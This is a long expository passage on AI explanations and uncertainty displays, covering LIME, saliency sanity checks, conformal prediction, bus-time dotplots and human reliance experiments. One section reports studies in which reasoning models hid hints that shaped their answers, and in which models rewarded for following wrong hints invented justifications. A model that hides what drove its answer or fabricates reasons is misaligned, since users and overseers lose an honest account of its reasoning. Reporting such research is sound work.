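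LIME's explanations aren't always unstable. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case, and LIME picked the same top features, including race and age, in nearly every run. They called these explanations trustworthy and concluded that COMPAS probably used demographic information. Calling the explanations trustworthy is reasonable if it means that the random error was small. The conclusion about COMPAS is weaker, because an imitation can use race as a stand-in for something that COMPAS measures but the imitation's data lack.

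### Putting an interval on an attribution

Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that LIME can estimate how well its simple model fits and show this to the user, so leaving the estimate off the screen is a design choice. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, went further and gave each feature's score an interval. Their BayesLIME treats the gap between the real model and the simple one as random noise, and uses its size to calculate how uncertain each score is. BayesSHAP does the same for SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory.

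The result is a 95 percent credible interval, a range that contains the true score with 95 percent probability if the method's assumptions hold. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped, so it was unclear which feature ranked first. With 2,000 copies, the intervals were narrow enough to put the defendant's sex clearly first. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many copies. The number needed for a fairly precise explanation also varies by case, and ranged from 200 to 20,000 for images of a handwritten 4.

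Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by calculating them from 100 copies and comparing them with scores from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals contained the 10,000-copy score between 91 and 97 percent of the time, depending on the data, and BayesSHAP's between 88 and 98 percent. The intervals were well calibrated, but the scores from 10,000 copies came from the same kind of simple model, so the comparison did not test how well that model fits. In the loan example, the interval around 33 points would shrink towards nothing with more copies, but the user would still not learn that removing the missed payment changes the estimate by 45. BayesLIME separately measures how badly the simple model fits, and a screen would need to show that as well.

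Slack and colleagues also ran a small study in which 31 people tried to recognise digits after the researchers hid the parts that each method rated most important. People made more mistakes when BayesLIME's choices were hidden (31 percent) than when LIME's were (26 percent), so BayesLIME's most confident explanations picked out more informative parts. The study did not test whether people make better decisions when they can see the intervals.

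### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and redrew the heat map after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

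The plain gradient, which shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test, and so did GradCAM. But maps from two other methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no training. With two further methods, the numbers behind the map changed but the outline of the bird remained visible, so a person judging by eye could have mistaken a useless network's map for a sensible explanation.

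In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so a network could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. If a hospital trained a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, an equally convincing map would not explain anything about the disease.

Later work has made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the right answer. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure noise scores very well because two random patterns don't resemble each other. They also found that, in a more direct test of faithfulness, guided backpropagation was better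 than the plain gradient at identifying the regions that changed the network's output when blurred.

Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should change only partly when a model's later layers are randomised, because the earlier layers still don't respond to the same empty patches of sky. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but it doesn't explain why a map would stay the same after every layer had been randomised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task. A heat map that covers the right object is weak evidence that the model used that object, especially when the picture contains little else.

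### Written reasons that omit the cause

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer, which seems to offer a better explanation than coloured pixels. To test these written reasons, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

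In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hints it had used only 25 percent of the time, and those of DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. This is a problem for readers, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models on tests that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the tests they mentioned the hint in less than 2 percent of cases, and they often invented a justification for the wrong answer.

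Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Hints towards a wrong answer changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70 percent of them. The rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent across models, with no clear relation to model size. Among types of hint, it was lowest, at 36 percent, when the model was told it had given the same answer before, and highest, at 79 percent, when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

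These rates are rough estimates too. Young's figure for R1 was 75 percent, almost double Anthropic's, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. When Young judged the same 10,276 cases with a second automatic method, the overall rate rose from 70 to 83 percent. Both studies found that models often omit the hint, but neither supports a single figure for how often. Newer Claude models still follow wrong hints, but less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

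Models omit the hint more often from the final answer, which is the part people usually read. Using a cruder keyword count, Young found some mention of the hint in about 88 percent of the chains of thought but only 29 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A user who sees only the final answer and its justification would usually not learn about the hint, even when the chain of thought mentions it.

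*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer, and leaving out one influence doesn't make the rest false. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account. But someone deciding whether to accept the answer most needs to know about the hint, because the model would have answered differently without it.

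### What explanations do to people's decisions

Even experts can read too much into an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using attribution plots to examine a model of people's incomes, and surveyed 197 more. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as filling in missing ages with the average, 38. The plots showed an odd spike at 38, a clue to the fault, but some participants took it at face value or thought of a reason for it. Few of those surveyed could correctly describe what the plots showed. The study shows that a visible clue isn't enough to expose a fault if people assume that the tool is right. It had no comparison group working without plots, so it can't show that the plots made people worse at finding faults.

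*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) compared AI advice with and without explanations. About 1,600 online workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, at 84 percent on the reviews and 65 percent on the LSAT. Its advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, as in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

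Doctors have more knowledge to help them resist a model's mistakes, but heat maps did little to protect them from biased models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and X-rays of patients with breathing failure and asked them to identify the cause. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps.

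The heat maps therefore recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost to the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. A biased model's map sometimes highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which clinicians could have taken as a warning. But two-thirds of them didn't know that such models could be biased, so they had little reason to read the map that way.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. In their first experiment, 27 students solved puzzles by working out the missing panel in a visual pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or written text. Accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent with the AI's choice and then stayed at 49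 percent with the explanation. Confidence, measured on a five-point scale, barely moved with the AI's choice (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation, even though the answers were no more accurate. Because the group was small, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the explanations on accuracy.

The same researchers got a very different result with the LSAT. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5 percent right, while those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5 percent, which beat the AI's own 60 percent. They agreed with the AI more often when it was right (89 percent, against 62.5) and found the correct answer more often when it was wrong (47.5 percent, against 27.5), though they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Explanations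 by human experts, taken from Bansal's study, raised accuracy only to 55.5 percent. With 20 people in each group, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results are clear evidence that explanations don't always make people more gullible.

An explanation could also describe the AI's uncertainty. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people who each saw an AI's verdict on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty that pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted, and a third group got no explanation. All three groups saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open two documents of evidence. For each claim, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

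| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

People accepted verdicts slightly more often with explanations of the verdict and slightly less often with explanations of the uncertainty, whether the verdict was right or wrong, but these differences were not statistically significant. Participants also found some of the uncertainty explanations confusing. One explanation, about wind turbines, listed the same document as evidence both for and against the claim.

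The evidence documents probably matter more here than the explanations. Nearly everyone opened at least one, and people in all three groups cited the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than the AI's verdict or certainty. Those with explanations opened fewer documents and still told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well, so the explanations may have saved them some reading. The experiment can't show what explanations would do where people have no evidence to open, such as when a bank customer receives a credit decision.

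### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a reason for these mixed results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it, and that many earlier experiments used explanations that took as much effort to check as doing the task. A simple version of the calculation is that checking pays when

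p × r × v > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, r is the chance that a check will catch and correct the error, v is the value of a right answer and c is the cost of the effort. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, a check catches half its errors and a right answer earns £1, then checking is worth at most 10p of effort. An explanation helps if it raises r or lowers c. It does harm if it merely looks convincing, because people then underestimate p and don't bother to check.

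In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. The explanation was a line from the start to the exit the AI recommended, and it crossed a wall if the AI was wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where following the line was much quicker than solving the maze, but made little difference in easy ones, because people could solve those themselves. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to check, and it fell when a right answer earned more money.

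The condition holds when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify, and the explanation supplies what a person needs to verify it. A chatbot can quote the contract clause that supports its answer, or show a calculation line by line. In the puzzle game that Poelitz and colleagues used, an exact description of the AI's chosen piece gave people what they needed to check the move, and they accepted fewer wrong ones. The LSAT result also fits fairly well, since readers can compare a written argument with the passage, whereas they have to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. But the experts' explanations were also written arguments and helped much less, so ease of checking can't be the whole reason.

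Heat maps and feature attributions usually don't let people check whether a model's answer is right. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows a doctor where to look, but she still has to read the X-ray to know whether the patch is pneumonia. If a chart attributes 20 points of a defendant's risk score to an earlier arrest, the judge has nothing to compare that number with. These explanations help mainly when the fault is obvious from the list of inputs, as when the attribution method LIME showed that a program was sorting religious messages by the word "Posting".

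How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what the reader wants to check. If an AI's line through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, even if the AI found the exit some other way. But a judge who wants to know whether a score depended on the defendant's neighbourhood, or a doctor who suspects that a model is reacting to a patient's age, is asking about the model itself. An unfaithful explanation can give them a reassuring answer that they have no comparable way to check.

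## Displays that show the uncertainty: do decisions improve?

A screen can show how far off a verdict might be instead of explaining it. Collins and Evans wanted broadcasters to do this by drawing a circle around the tennis ball, and weather forecasters do it when they give a 30 percent chance of rain. Designers have also tried error bars, rows of dots, percentages beside an AI's advice, lists of possible answers and shaded words. People don't always decide better with these displays, even though they give more information than a bare verdict. In one experiment, marking the uncertain words in an AI's answers made people agree with the AI more often.

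### Error bars

An error bar is a line through an estimate that marks a range around it, but viewers often can't tell which range it stands for. Suppose a transport agency times 100 journeys on one route and finds an average of 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10. If journey times follow a normal distribution, a bar showing the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 28 to 32 minutes, while a bar covering about 95% of individual journeys would run from about 10 to 50.

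| What the bar shows | Calculation | Range in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (typical error of the average) | 30 ± 10/√100 | 29 to 31 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the average | 30 ± 1.96 × 1 | about 28 to 32 |
| Standard deviation of single journeys | 30 ± 10 | 20 to 40 |
| 95 percent prediction interval for the next journey | 30 ± 1.96 × 10 | about 10 to 50 |

A passenger with a train to catch needs the last row. If she mistakes the confidence interval for the range of likely journey times, she will allow 32 minutes and be late about 42 percent of the time. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review of ways to measure and communicate uncertainty, reports that confidence intervals can mislead people more than prediction intervals do.

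Readers who know which range they are seeing can still misinterpret it. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, mention the common but mistaken belief that two averages do not differ significantly if their confidence intervals overlap. For example, averages of 10 and 13, each with a standard error of 1, have 95 percent intervals that overlap between about 11 and 12. But the standard error of the difference is √2, or about 1.4, so the difference of 3 is more than twice its standard error and is statistically significant.

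People also misread ranges. When a forecast gives a range for tomorrow's highest temperature, some readers take the lower end to be the overnight low, so they see two definite numbers and don't realize that either is uncertain.

### Dots for bus times

Kay and colleagues wanted a display that people could read at a glance on a phone. They worked with OneBusAway, an app that shows when the next bus should arrive. A rider who sees "5 minutes" may go to buy a coffee and miss the bus if it comes after only two minutes.

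A quantile dotplot shows a bus forecast as a small number of equally likely arrival times. Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution centred on 10 minutes from now, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. To draw 20 dots, the software divides the distribution into 20 slices of equal probability and puts a dot at the median of each. The first three dots fall at about 4.1, 5.7 and 6.5 minutes, and the dots are most crowded around 10. Two of the 20 dots lie to the left of 6 minutes, so a rider can see that the bus has about a 10 percent chance of coming before then (the exact figure is 9 percent).

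Kay and colleagues tested the design on 541 people, most of whom already used the app. Participants estimated probabilities from 20 dots, 100 dots, a row of stripes and a smooth curve. Their estimates were slightly more precise with 20 dots than with the curve, by a factor of about 1.15. With 100 dots they did no better than with the curve, perhaps because people were unwilling to count that many.

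Reading a probability correctly is only useful if it leads to a better decision. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls and colleagues had 408 people each make up to 40 decisions about when to go to the bus stop. They compared nine ways of showing uncertainty with a display of only the predicted time. Participants earned coins worth real money. In one scenario, they gained 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop.

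With these payoffs, a rider needs to know more than the most likely arrival time. Suppose the next bus always comes 20 minutes after the first. Staying home for one more minute usually gains her 22 coins, 8 from television and 14 from a shorter wait. If the bus comes during that minute, she loses about 550, because she waits 20 minutes longer and has 20 minutes less at brunch. So another minute at home is worth it only while the chance of the bus coming in that minute is below about 4 percent. In the dotplot example, that means getting to the stop about 5 minutes from now, although the app shows 10.

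People who saw 50 dots earned 97 percent of what a perfect decision-maker could expect, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the predicted time. Their decisions were also more consistent. Curves showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment worked nearly as well, although earlier research had suggested that the public would find them confusing. Sentences giving the chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later had mixed results. The versions that used 60 and 99 percent helped, but the one that used 85 percent was little better than showing no uncertainty.

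*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that every forecast in this experiment had a different average, so an ideal reader who knew the full set of forecasts could have worked out the whole distribution from the average alone. In principle, the dots added no information. The gain therefore came from showing the uncertainty in a form that people could use.

Practice also helped. Participants learned after each decision whether they had caught the bus, and with the best displays their results improved by about 5 points over the experiment. Jurors don't get the daily feedback that bus riders do, so they may gain less from even a very good display.

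### Probabilities in weather forecasts

Many officials would rather be told what to do than be given a probability distribution. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, quotes a US Army general who told meteorologists, "We need less data and more decision-level information." But people don't always follow definite instructions. Before Hurricane Ike in 2008, about 40 percent of the residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed, although officials had warned them of "certain death".

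In a 2012 experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, summarised by Kay and colleagues, participants managed a virtual budget and decided each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost money, and so did failing to salt before a freeze. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than people who saw only the predicted temperature or were told only the best decision. Those who received both the advice and the probability did best.

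People did worse when they knew the right answer because good advice often looks wrong afterwards. If salting costs £1,000 and icy roads cost £6,000, a manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17 percent. The correct advice on nights with a 20 percent chance is therefore to salt, even though the roads won't freeze on four out of five of those nights. Kay and colleagues suggest that after a few apparent false alarms, people stop trusting the advice and ignore it. Someone who has seen "20 percent" knows that a dry road the next morning doesn't make the forecast wrong.

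This helps reconcile the result with the loan experiment, where specialists did best with a plain yes-or-no signal. The best cut-off there was 50 percent, so correct advice would usually look correct too. When the cut-off is far from 50 percent, correct advice will often seem mistaken, and people need the probability to understand why they should keep following it.

LeClerc's dissertation extends the work to several other weather and climate decisions. Non-experts consistently made better decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty, though the best way to express it varied with the situation. These were laboratory tasks with clear costs, but a family deciding whether to flee a hurricane must also consider its home, its pets and where to go.

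### Confidence scores beside AI advice

An AI system can show a confidence score next to each answer, such as "80 percent". If the score is calibrated, people can follow the AI when the score is high and use their own judgment when it is low. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this idea with 72 people who predicted whether someone in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year.

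Most experiments of this kind use an AI that is much better than the participants, so any display that increases trust will also improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by making the participants about as good as the AI. They trained participants on the task and showed them how often people of each age, occupation and so on earned above the limit. A correct answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and the researchers checked these figures for accuracy.

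People who saw the model's confidence scores relied on it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, even when they couldn't see its prediction before handing over the decision. But their decisions were no more accurate than without the scores.

Zhang and colleagues think the reason is that participants struggled with the same cases as the model. A confidence score can help a person see when to doubt the AI, but doubting it improves her decisions only if her own answers are more accurate in those cases. Suppose an AI has low confidence in 30 of 100 cases and gets 60 percent of those right. If she stops following it on those cases, her total stays the same if she is also right 60 percent of the time, rises by six if she is right 80 percent of the time, and falls by six if she is right 40 percent of the time.

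Some participants saw a fact that the model lacked, the person's marital status, and were told that the model lacked it. But a model trained without marital status was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the full model, so the extra fact probably helped very little. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

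### Scores that are wrong themselves

A badly calibrated confidence score can do more harm than a verdict with no score, because it encourages people to rely on it. *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans* describes a test of four AI systems on 1,208 new photographs of household objects. Overall, the systems looked well calibrated, with average confidence of 46 percent and accuracy of 44 percent. But for labels with at least 80 percent confidence, average confidence was 90 percent and accuracy was only 63 percent.

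Someone who can identify such objects correctly 75 percent of the time should accept the system's label over her own if she sees "90 percent" and believes it. But if the label is actually right 63 percent of the time, accepting it lowers her accuracy by 12 percentage points. The exact gap is debatable, because the researchers measured accuracy by asking judges how many people would say that each label fitted the picture, and a label such as "indoor" can be true even if few people would think of it.

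Language models have similar problems. In the puzzle game that Poelitz and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 gave its moves an average probability of 97 percent of being right, but 53 percent were. Rescaling the probabilities could correct the average, but it did not make the probabilities any better at separating right moves from wrong ones. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one gave a more realistic average of 55 percent.

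Even those better figures failed on the harder moves that Poelitz and colleagues showed to people. On those moves, the model's reported confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, which explains why hedges based on it were so unhelpful. The figures were also poor when the board contained several similar pieces. Accuracy fell sharply but the model's uncertainty hardly rose, because it often chose a similar piece with almost as much confidence as it had given the correct one. A score can therefore be accurate across a large test and still fail in the cases where a person would want a warning.

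### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set lists several possible answers and is guaranteed to include the true one at a stated rate. These sets are usually built with conformal prediction, which works with almost any model, even one whose probabilities aren't calibrated.

Suppose a program identifies animals in photographs, and its developers want the right animal to be on the list 90 percent of the time. They take 99 photographs that the program has not trained on and whose answers they know. For each one, they calculate a score that measures how badly the model did:

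score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct animal

They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 0.85, as the cut-off. For each new photograph, the program lists every animal whose score would be 0.85 or less, meaning every animal it gives a probability of at least 15 percent.

| New photograph | Model's probabilities | List shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | fox 97%, dog 2%, cat 1% | fox |
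| Animal partly hidden | fox 45%, dog 30%, cat 20%, wolf 5% | fox, dog, cat |

Using the 90th score as the cut-off gives the list a 90% chance of including the correct animal, provided the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than the cut-off. A longer list means that the model is less sure.

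The guarantee is an average over cases and does not hold for each one. If 80 percent of the photographs are easy and their lists contain the right animal 98 percent of the time, the lists for the difficult 20 percent need to contain it only 58 percent of the time (0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90). A person looking at a difficult photograph would be wrong to think that its list has a 90 percent chance of being right. The average also depends on which 99 photographs the developers happened to use, so the long-run rate for one program could easily be 87 or 93 percent. The argument for the guarantee fails if the new photographs come from a different camera or country.

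Trials with people have been fairly encouraging. In a randomised trial by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), participants were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that offered the same guarantee. Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results when people labelled images. On easy images, conformal lists were no better than the model's top answer, and sometimes worse. They helped most on images unlike those the model had trained on, especially when the lists were short. The formal guarantee doesn't cover such images, so the benefit must have come from giving people useful alternatives.

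A fixed-length list of a language model's likely answers can help people without making them much more accurate than the model alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People answered 28.4 percent of the questions correctly alone and 38.3 percent with the suggestions. The model alone scored 37.7 percent, which is lower by less than one question in 122.

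Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and this smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Most of the benefit therefore came from following the model, and the second answer helped correct its mistakes less than one might hope.

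Xu and colleagues also tried using the model's confidence to decide who should answer, without showing people anything. The program kept the model's answer when its confidence was high and could take the people's answer when it was low. This raised accuracy across all 952 test questions from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. The gain was small because only 8.9 percent of the questions were ones that the model got wrong and people got right, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were. Stronger models than GPT-5-mini are now common, and they probably make even fewer mistakes that a layperson could catch.

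### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

If nine of the ten claims in a chatbot's answer are solid, a single uncertainty score for the whole answer doesn't show which one to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail in how uncertainty is shown. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with a language model's answers, four of which were right. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering.

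One group saw no indication of uncertainty. A second saw a bar with one score that the model had estimated for its whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw the words on a red background that was darker where the model was less certain.

The shading came from the probabilities the model assigned to tokens, the short pieces of text it produces. Suppose a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The program takes their geometric mean, 0.71, and shows the word as 29 percent uncertain. This figure measures how predictable the word was, not whether the claim is true. A model may give "physician" a low probability only because "doctor" would have fit equally well, and it may assign high probabilities to the words of a popular myth.

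| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | no clear change | 62% |
| Separate arguments | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | no clear change | 65% |

Shading words made people agree with the AI more often. Agreement rose from 83 to 89 percent when the AI was right and from 52 to 57 percent when it was wrong, so the shading did not help people detect errors. Perhaps shading a few words red made the rest of the answer look reliable. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took.

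People who saw the diagram of arguments were less confident in their own answers, yet they clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. Kim and colleagues had found that a first-person hedge prompted people to search more, so people may check less after a warning that looks thorough than after a simpler one.

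This experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each display also used its own method of estimating uncertainty and its own visual design. The researchers kept overconfident scores because current models produce them. This makes the test realistic, but shaded words might work better with more accurate scores.

### Answering "undetermined"

A machine can also decline to give a verdict. Jülich (2026) proposes in *Upholding Epistemic Agency* that AI systems in high-stakes areas answer "asserted", "denied" or "undetermined". To assert or deny a claim, a system would have to supply a certificate, such as the source documents and a calculation that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Without one, it would have to answer "undetermined", however high its confidence.

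The proposal draws on the view of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that a mathematical statement is true only when someone can construct a proof of it. Jülich shows that an interface that always answers yes or no with a valid certificate must be able to settle every question it accepts. Few systems can do this outside narrow technical areas, so a system that answers only when it has a valid certificate will sometimes have to abstain. Jülich worries that even a well-calibrated chatbot can damage public debate by presenting contested political claims as settled.

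A certificate could make an answer easier to check than to find, as the line through the maze did in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. But Jülich offers no trial with users, and a system that abstains gives up some correct answers. Suppose a system would get 80 of 100 questions right, and it abstains on 25, of which it would have got 13 right. It now gets 67 of the remaining 75 right, so its accuracy rises from 80 to 89 percent. Whether people are better off depends on the other 25 questions. The total number of correct answers rises if people get more than 13 of those right, and falls if they guess badly or give up. Cricket can use an "umpire's call" because the umpire has already made a decision that can stand.

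Sometimes the machine could get the missing information by asking. Poelitz and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question on only 3.5 percent of instructions in the puzzle game, and GPT-5 on 16.7 percent. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on moves where the original AI player had picked the wrong piece. A question such as "Do you mean the lighter spiral?" is more useful than a hedge because the answer can fix the mistake.

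### Trust, time and blame

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website, to test whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, as people who publish numbers often fear. Giving a range with a number lowered trust in the number and its source only slightly. Saying in words that the number was uncertain lowered trust more. Joslyn and LeClerc found that people trusted weather forecasts more when the forecasts included probabilities. This was probably because participants saw the outcomes, and a forecast with a probability seemed less wrong when the most likely outcome didn't happen.

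A small loss of trust is no reason to hide the uncertainty if people trusted the number too much when it was shown alone. Losing trust would be harmful, though, if people began to ignore accurate figures, as some did with evacuation orders.

Hullman, who also worked on both bus studies, surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts and interviewed 13 prominent designers to learn why they leave out uncertainty. Many saw the value of showing it but often didn't, because they worried about confusing their audience or making the data look questionable. Some did not know how to calculate it. The bus studies suggest that the fear of confusion is exaggerated, at least for people who use a display repeatedly. The difficulty of calculating uncertainty is more serious, because an invented or careless error range also gives a false impression of precision.

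Reading a range takes some time and attention, though perhaps less than designers expect. Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues finished the whole experiment in about 10 minutes on average, or roughly 15 seconds per decision. Animations that show one possible outcome after another can help people judge probabilities, but people have to watch longer to get a more precise answer, so this format might suit a planning meeting better than an emergency ward.

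Showing uncertainty can also shift blame from the machine's owner to its user. Kay and colleagues prefer probabilities to instructions partly because they "leave people the agency to make mistakes". This is more attractive when the mistake is a missed bus than when a hospital buys a cheap diagnostic system, displays "62 percent" beside each result, and holds the doctor responsible for every error because the uncertainty was on the screen. The warning on Robert Williams's face-recognition report protected the state police who wrote it more than it protected him. A company that shows uncertainty should still be accountable for how often its system is wrong, and for whether a user could reasonably have done anything about it.

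### When these displays help

The bus app had several advantages that other systems lack. Its probabilities were realistic because they came from a model fitted to records of real buses. A rider who doubted the predicted time could leave earlier. She also knew how much it mattered to be on time, information the app did not have.

To be useful, a display needs figures that are accurate for the kind of case the user faces, not just calibrated on a general test, and that differ between the machine's right and wrong answers. A weather service can check this every day, because it learns each morning whether the roads froze. But a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so an error range on their scores would be partly guesswork.

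A viewer may know more than the model about the facts or about the stakes. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County had heard the caller's allegation, so a sign that a score was doubtful could have prompted them to go back to it. Road managers can benefit from a probability without having a better forecast of their own, as long as they know what ice and salt would cost them. In the income experiment, the payoffs were the same for every case and the participants knew little that the model didn't, so the confidence score could hardly improve their decisions.

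Finally, the viewer needs something else to do when the estimate is uncertain, such as ordering another test, searching for a better source or waiting. A lorry driver whose reading is 40.1 tonnes has good reason to want a second weighing, and he could see why if the scale displayed its margin of error. If the police don't allow one, he will know that the reading may be wrong but won't be able to check it.
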